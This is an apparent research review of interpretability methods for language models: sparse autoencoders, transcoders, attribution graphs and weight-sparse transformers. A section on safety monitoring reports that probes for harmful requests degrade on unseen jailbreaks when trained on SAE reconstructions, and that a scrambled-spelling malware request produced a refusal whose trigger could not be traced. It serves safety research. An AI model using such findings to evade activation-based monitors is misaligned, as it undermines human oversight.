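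The low readability score for the standard mixture of experts doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues' findings, because they examined neurons inside the experts, while Mankash and colleagues examined the coordinates where the experts' outputs are added together.

Mack and colleagues built a sparse dictionary into the model itself. Before each MLP in their ParityTransformer, an encoder picks a few active features from a very large set, and the MLP receives only a vector rebuilt from them. Storing a learned direction for every feature would use too much memory, so the model calculates each direction from the feature's index number. These directions are fixed in advance and nearly at right angles to one another, and training adapts the rest of the network to them.

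A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.808 after training on 20 billion tokens, while an ordinary transformer reached 2.828 after only 3 billion. Adjusting for the difference in computation per token, Mack and colleagues estimate that the ParityTransformer needs 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to similar capability. It did at least as well as an ordinary transformer with a sparse autoencoder on several tests of its features, including how well researchers could use them to steer the model.

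They also tried extra training terms, including one that rewards features whose strength varies widely across inputs. A version of the model with these terms had a loss of 2.842, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage on the LAMBADA test fell from 31.1% to 26.4%. Adding penalties to make features more selective can therefore reduce capability further, even within a sparse design.

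Researchers disagree about whether there is always a trade-off. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites one study in which models improved when they became less monosemantic and another in which more monosemantic models were more capable, and calls the question unsettled. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found less monosemanticity in the larger ones. It proposes suppressing monosemantic neurons to make models more capable. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that monosemantic neurons make a model less capable. The experiments on children's stories suggest the conflicting results may depend partly on whether the layers were also widened.

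### Fitting a dictionary afterwards

A sparse autoencoder leaves the finished model alone. Its dictionary has n directions, far more than there are numbers in the activation x. Gao and colleagues subtract a learned offset b, multiply by a table that gives each dictionary entry a score, and keep only the k largest scores:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

To rebuild the activation, they multiply each surviving score by its entry's direction, add the results and restore the offset:

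x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts both tables and the offset to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Earlier SAEs used a penalty on the total strength of the active entries, which limited their number only indirectly and pulled their values towards zero. TopK instead fixes the number of active entries, L0, at k. Many entries also stop activating altogether during training. Gao and colleagues found that this happened to as many as 90% of entries without countermeasures, but to only 7% in their largest dictionary with them.

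An SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately without identifying the right concepts. In the five-arrow example, features 1 and 3 together produce an activation along arrow 2. An SAE that had all five correct directions but could use only one entry would reconstruct this activation perfectly with feature 2, even though feature 2 isn't active.

Error falls as the dictionary grows and rises as k shrinks. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

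error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where error is the fraction of variance unexplained. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. Putting numbers into the formula gives the following predictions.

| Dictionary entries | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
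| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active entries, making the dictionary 128 times larger removes just over a quarter of the error. Extrapolating the trend to an infinitely large dictionary still leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. Allowing more active entries reduces the error but makes each activation harder to read. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues also found that simple text patterns described entries best when dictionaries were large and few entries were active.

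The constant term describes how trained dictionaries behave over the range of sizes Gao and colleagues tested. It isn't a mathematical lower limit on the error. As they point out, an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation from a single entry by having an entry for every possible activation, though it would explain nothing. They suggest that the constant may come from structure that isn't sparse, such as noise in the activations. The remaining error affects the model's predictions, since even the SAE with 16 million entries left GPT-4 performing like a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

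### What the dictionary leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to reconstruct. For SAEs on Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. They called the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE.

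In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 entries active, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, so the fall in total error must have come from the linear part. Engels and colleagues infer that the part that shrank comes from absent features, which larger dictionaries learn. When they extrapolated the trends to much larger dictionaries, some linear error remained. On this account, a bigger dictionary removes only the error from absent features and leaves the rest of the linear error and all of the nonlinear error.

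The division into linear and nonlinear error depends on extrapolating from the SAE sizes tested, but other experiments suggest that the two parts do differ. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the linear error did, and its features were harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise. Larger SAEs mostly have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so comparing two SAEs of different sizes may not reveal what both miss.

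In 2024, as Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee found that replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction raised a model's loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAE errors are systematically damaging. But the effect disappeared when follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations.

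This is probably because changes in most random directions have little effect on later layers, whereas the difference between two real activations contains information the model uses. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic changes of the same size, but they can still do more damage than random noise with the same squared error.

It is hard to check whether an SAE finds the units a model uses, because for most models no one knows what those are. The sparse model of children's stories is an exception, since its MLP output is by design a sum of at most eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on that output, with the same dictionary size and the same number of active entries. The SAE reproduced the output closely, with a normalised squared error of 0.038, but did not recover most of the vectors that produced it. When they matched each true vector with the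 closest dictionary entry, the average cosine similarity was 0.465, compared with roughly 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which also sees the layer's input, reached 0.709.

Dictionaries can also differ between training runs. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs trained from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Their reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but their dictionaries kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 further passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that, when training is short, reconstruction can look finished while dictionaries match little better than chance. Stopping training when the error levels off may therefore give a list of concepts that another run would not reproduce.

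### Whether safety-relevant information survives

For safety, the average error matters less than whether the reconstruction keeps the information needed for monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with probes that detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen.

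The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe trained on the original activations scored about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A probe of the same kind trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on those prompts, misranking about one pair in twenty instead of one in a thousand. Its score on familiar test prompts was only 0.0018 lower, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed nearly all of the difference. Further training of the SAE on conversations reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

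The SAE may have discarded information that the probe needed for the new jailbreaks, or the information may still be there but mixed with other cues, so that the probe learned the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but either would be a problem for anyone monitoring the reconstruction instead of the original.

Smith and colleagues also tried probes that used only a few SAE features. These probes did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but worse than the ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected them to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe limited to a few clear concepts has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. Because of this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

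Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five standard kinds of probe improved performance when the best probe for each task was chosen on validation data. With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes showed no benefit over ordinary logistic regression in a direct comparison.

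On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, such as text in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. For three of these tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues ranked the SAE features by how relevant their descriptions seemed and removed the less relevant ones. This helped in two of the three, which suggests that irrelevant features caused some of the failures but not all. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

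The researcher Sam Marks objected to the conclusion drawn from sparse probes, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better. The experiments test whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and the answer could be no for reasons unrelated to SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the change in priorities rested on many failures, not only this one, and that a large gap on something as important as harmful intent still counts against SAEs. Marks's objection is persuasive for probes that use a few features, but less so for the probes trained on whole reconstructions, which lost accuracy even without that restriction.

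Another participant pointed out that a model may not have the same concept of harmful intent as the people who labelled the prompts. An SAE could capture the model's concept faithfully and still predict the labels poorly. On this view, a fairer test of fidelity would be predicting what the model does, such as whether it refuses. That is reasonable when the goal is to explain the model, but a developer who wants to detect harmful requests needs the human definition.

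Goodfire, an interpretability company, is only partly right to argue that earlier evaluations may have underestimated SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels in one set of experiments, and both they and the DeepMind team tested on unfamiliar data.

SAEs did help find mistakes in the data. While building their probes, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the ordinary linear probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

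Marks sees more promise in cases where no one has labelled data that isolates the unwanted concept. His example is a classifier that relies partly on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. He and his colleagues used descriptions of SAE features to find and remove the ones related to gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, which makes him less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

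## Replacing layers with sparse approximations of what they compute

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation that the model has already computed. The description may be incomplete, but it implies nothing about how the model computed the activation. A transcoder approximates the computation itself by predicting an MLP block's output from its input.

Researchers moved to transcoders because SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP. How strongly a feature before the block affects one after it depends on which neurons are active, which varies with the input. When a transcoder replaces the neurons, each of its features receives a weighted sum of earlier features. Olah writes that he underestimated how radical this change was. If an SAE's features are readable and account for the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain, even if awkwardly. But a transcoder with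 readable features and accurate outputs can still compute those outputs by a different method from the MLP's, and that method may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it approximates, so its features don't correspond to particular weights in the model. Someone who finds a fault in the model by studying the transcoder still doesn't know which weights to change.

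### Replacing every MLP block at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, developed at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, and the encoder E_l turns it into feature values. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Each decoder D turns the features of one layer into a contribution to the MLP output of another, and ŷ_l is the predicted output. *CLT-Forge* (2026) explains that an ordinary transcoder uses only features from the same layer, which leaves just the last term. The extra decoders are useful because models often amplify the same feature over several layers, and one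 cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues then built a replacement model by replacing every MLP output in the original model with the transcoder's prediction. Attention runs as usual. Errors can build up from layer to layer, because the transcoder was trained on the original model's activations but now receives activations altered by its own earlier errors. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model matched the original's most probable next token in 50% of cases.

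*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this figure as the share of prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. But Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" ones. Agreement could therefore be higher on ordinary text, where easy tokens are common.

The loss in performance seems to depend on how much of the model the transcoders replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers at all positions. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders performed similarly.

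Training transcoders to match the model's final output, instead of each layer's output, could reduce the accumulated error. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried this in their four-layer model, their own method lost its advantage over transcoders, but the transcoders did well mainly on the objective they were trained on. Their features were also less coherent than those of transcoders trained layer by layer. A surrogate trained only to match the final output has more freedom to compute it differently from the model.

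### Error terms and the model of a single prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They add these differences back as constants, called error terms, and hold attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. On that prompt, the local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly.

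The match is guaranteed, so it doesn't measure the transcoder's quality. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would match perfectly, because the error terms would equal the entire output of every MLP.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, measured how closely a surrogate matches its original with and without error terms. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat and compared the resulting surrogate with the original model on ten samples. The average KL divergence was 0.0014 nats with error terms and 46.96 without them. Guessing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a KL of at most 10.4 nats, so the transcoders alone appear to be far worse than guessing. Wagle and colleagues conclude that error terms are necessary for a faithful approximation. A more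 worrying reading is that the readable part of this surrogate explains very little. These transcoders are tiny, though, with no more features than the residual stream has dimensions, and much larger ones should do better.

The error terms also stay fixed when a researcher suppresses a feature, even though the transcoder's true error would usually change. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made matching changes in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably over later layers. The effects diverged more in size than in direction, and larger dictionaries made this worse.

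### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of how the local replacement model arrives at one output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from one feature to another has the value

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

An edge's weight is the sum over every direct route between the two features, including routes through the frozen attention. Because everything between features is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation cannot be traced back past them.

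A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

Their graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum, which together favour 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the 6. The last-digit path weakened, the size paths mostly remained, and the model answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern isn't completely reliable, since suppressing the 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning (6 + 6) predicts 92.

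These tests provide weaker evidence for the graph than they seem to. With attention frozen, changing a feature will almost certainly have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. Only the effects further downstream can show that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. In a broader check on 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

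Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores that measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. It defines replacement as the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error node.

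Suppose the output takes 70% of its input from feature A and 30% from an error node, while A takes half of its input from a token and half from another error node. Only 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the influence on the output traces back to the token, so the replacement score is 0.35. The completeness score is higher, (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) / 1.7 ≈ 0.62, because it averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by that node's influence on the output.

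On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. The gap in replacement may mostly reflect shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If each step preserves the fraction given by the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the measured scores. Shorter paths are an improvement only if the original model also uses them, which neither score measures.

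The scores don't simply follow reconstruction error either. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the design that scored highest on both had a slightly larger reconstruction error than the runner-up.

Error nodes can dominate a graph in cases that safety researchers would want explained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell from the graph what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was very unlike the transcoder's training data, as attempts to get around safety training often are.

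### A data point that only the transcoder memorised

In Olah's absolute-value example, the original layer is known exactly, so any extra mechanism must come from the transcoder. Each input coordinate is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the correct solution almost exactly, with one feature for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side.

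Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the data. The transcoder developed the memorised feature described earlier, which adds

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. The offset b keeps the feature inactive unless p·x, the sum of the first three coordinates, is large.

The feature forms because memorising p takes only one active feature, whereas the correct solution needs three, one for each 1. The ordinary features for those three coordinates also shift so that they do not activate on p. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often p recurred and how strongly training favoured sparsity, so it required both repetition and pressure towards sparsity. Both are present when researchers train transcoders on web text, which contains many exact repeats.

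A language model may well memorise some text, in which case a faithful transcoder should have a feature for it. But a researcher who finds such a feature can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the model or the transcoder memorised the text.

Olah's penalty on differences between the two Jacobians mostly fixes this example, although the features for the first three coordinates remain slightly shifted. Comparing weights directly would not work, because reordering neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes a ReLU layer's weights without changing what it computes or its Jacobian. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and a fix that works on a layer of independent absolute values may not work on a real MLP.

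Real transcoders have a milder form of the problem, in which broad features tend to split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In the extreme, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, a transcoder could assign a separate feature to every training example. When they enlarged their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion. The number of weight pieces used by their method stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 regardless of how many they allowed. They attribute this to the requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, which makes overly narrow pieces interfere with one another.

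### A step that the transcoder skipped

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation look shallower than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a small network built by hand. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

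e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. One of e and f is therefore 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It gives 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that did not differ and cancelled the corresponding values.

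The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what would happen if an engineer set e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer read them. The real network would always output 0, but the transcoder would still predict 1 for the four true inputs because its features read a, b, c and d directly. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps, and the second step read only e, f, g and h.

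The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues charge each feature an amount proportional to

tanh(c × activation × length of the feature's decoders)

where c is a constant and the length is that of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If each vector has length 1, two joined together have length √2, or about 1.41, and N have length √N. Take c × activation = 1. A feature with one decoder costs tanh(1) = 0.76, and a feature with two costs tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Writing to a second layer therefore adds 0.13, while using a separate feature there would add another 0.76. In designs that simply fix the number of active features, extra decoders cost nothing at all.

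The researchers suggest summing the lengths of the decoders, so that N of them would count as N instead of √N. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3, an open model, replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. This may be because the tanh flattens out for large values. Even with the lengths summed, the second decoder would add only tanh(2) − tanh(1) = 0.20.

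Other readers questioned how much the example proves. One asked why it matters, since a single layer could compute the same function. The researchers answered that a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, which it did in two steps. Another reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder's output is wrong, and said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Such inputs should be easy to find. With a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real network outputs 2 even though c and d are equal, and nothing makes a lookup table fitted to 16 other inputs do the same. The researchers agreed that the test would be interesting but didn't accept it as a definition of unfaithfulness, because two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. The second reader's standard seems too narrow for safety purposes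 if it covers only ordinary inputs, since the engineer's intervention also exposes the difference.

### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a possible case of this unfaithfulness in a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. In the longer path, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other. The merged graph was easier to read but left out this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the merged graph is unfaithful.

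*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* looks for broader signs of unfaithfulness. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained jointly on the same data had similar numbers at every layer, so the activations themselves don't explain the imbalance. In attribution graphs for a few dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but built up steadily through the layers with ordinary ones.

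Their most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the graph from ordinary transcoders, some features promote any form of the word "sell", while others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another present-tense verb. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features and leads almost directly from early token features to the answer. The ordinary graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation.

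Suppressing the verb-list features in the original model changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. This is good evidence that the cross-layer graph leaves out something the model can use.

This is weaker evidence that the cross-layer transcoder generally misrepresents the model's mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma. The model may use a shallow lookup, and the ordinary transcoders may have added structure that it doesn't have. The two kinds of transcoder also came from different developers, so differences in training could explain part of the contrast. One reader thought the licence case showed only that this transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that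 the penalty makes such omissions likely, and that they were working on more cases. Their hand-built network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical for the far more varied inputs of a language model.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Transcoders exist because single neurons are hard to interpret, but Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of the features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7.

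Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but were active much more often than other features. Two thirds of the way through the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, they made up 6% of the dictionary and 58% of all feature activity. In the largest, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activity. They were rare in early layers.

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

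It is therefore unclear whether transcoders are needed. Arora and colleagues reported in January 2026 that circuits built from raw neurons can in some settings be as sparse and faithful as circuits built from learned features, given a suitable method for tracing influence. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were clearly worse than learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found neurons worse in Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons and changed nothing else. Neurons had the advantage on KL divergence described earlier only with the trained linear correction. The same pattern held in other models.

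The KL comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL, while the transcoders were trained to reconstruct each layer's output. Some of the gap may come from this difference, since Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders do best on whatever objective they are trained on. Even so, the correction is small and adds no new features, so the active neurons must already contain most of what the model's predictions depend on.

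The remaining transcoder features are much less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point, and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other.

| Features in the dictionary | Features found again | Of those, neuron features | Share of activity from features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
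| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

When the dictionary was made about 30 times larger, the number of features that a second run would also find little more than doubled. In the largest dictionary, over 86% of activity came from features without a close match in the second run. An attribution graph built from these transcoders would therefore mostly consist of parts that depend on a random choice made before training.

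The instability is partly due to the training method. In these transcoders, many features that don't match neurons had barely moved from their random starting directions, but in another transcoder, trained with JumpReLU, most of the features in use had moved a long way. Starting features at neuron directions instead raised the share that resembled a neuron after training from 11% to 92%, with no loss of reconstruction quality. Very different dictionaries can evidently imitate the layer about equally well, so accurate imitation doesn't show that a dictionary's features are the model's own units.

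Cross-layer transcoders may have the same weakness. In two open ones, features that wrote more to other layers tended to resemble neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections aren't faithful. But a feature that combines neurons from several layers would also resemble each of them less, even if the combination were real.

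Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but noticeably harder over their full range, a weakness that Elhage and colleagues also suspected in SoLU. Transcoders are better at detecting very specific patterns, too. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 76% of phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded to the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly, compared with almost none for neurons. However, the rate was only 2.6% for a standard transcoder for another model.

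Transcoders can also separate a neuron's different meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features at the same layer combine two to four neurons and respond only to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that transcoders can resolve some real polysemanticity, but they are unsure how far the model itself represents the concepts these features pick out.

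## Setting most weights to zero

Transcoders limit how many units are active at once, but each active feature can still connect to thousands of others. Developers can limit the connections instead by setting most of a network's weights to zero. If each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, the network can less easily spread one concept over many coordinates.

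*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models that a team at OpenAI trained this way on Python code. Most of them have eight layers and a design similar to GPT-2's. At each training step, a standard optimiser updates all the weights. The algorithm then keeps the entries with the largest magnitude in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The permitted number of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, and by the end about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

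The team also made activations mildly sparse, with about a quarter of the values nonzero at each point. They left one component dense, a table that adds a fixed score to each possible next token based on the current token. Without it, the model would have to use some of its few connections to memorise which tokens commonly follow which.

### Smaller circuits for more compute

The team wrote 20 small tasks to test whether sparse models were easier to understand. Each task is a choice between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" comes next.

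For each task, they pruned the model, which means searching for the smallest circuit that can still do the task. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons, single channels inside attention, and single coordinates that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node an adjustable number and keeps the node if that number is positive. Otherwise, it fixes the node at its average activation over the training data. An optimiser adjusts the numbers to minimise

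task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where the constant c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The team usually looked for circuits with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At similar pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the tasks.

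If the total number of weights (zeros included) stays the same, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss, because the same number of connections can go in more places and each neuron has fewer of them. OpenAI's public announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), suggests that larger models could therefore be both capable and readable. But the team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

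Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. That is far more than the 8 to 14 times that Mack and colleagues estimated for training a model with sparse activations. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fill a block. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on blocks but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. Better software could narrow the gap, but the team argues that even a chip designed for scattered connections would need extra wiring and could not match a chip built for dense models. They conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach the capability of the best dense models.

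### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the input so far is `print("hello` and the model must predict which quotation mark comes next. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value from there to the current position. A positive value raises the score of a double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a single quote.

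The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may matter elsewhere. The team also found that only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

A more complicated circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends equally to every token so far, so it averages the detector's output over those tokens. A later head applies a threshold to this average, and the model writes two brackets if the average exceeds it.

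Because the model uses an average, it should mistake a long enough nested list for a flat one. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list of the same length with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1 and the model would classify it as flat. The team tried longer lists on the unpruned model, and it did start to close nested lists with one bracket. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment earlier in the code.

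Dense models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists, so someone who had studied only the sparse model would have predicted this weakness in them. The shared failure is weaker evidence that the dense models also average over brackets, since other ways of tracking depth could get worse with length too.

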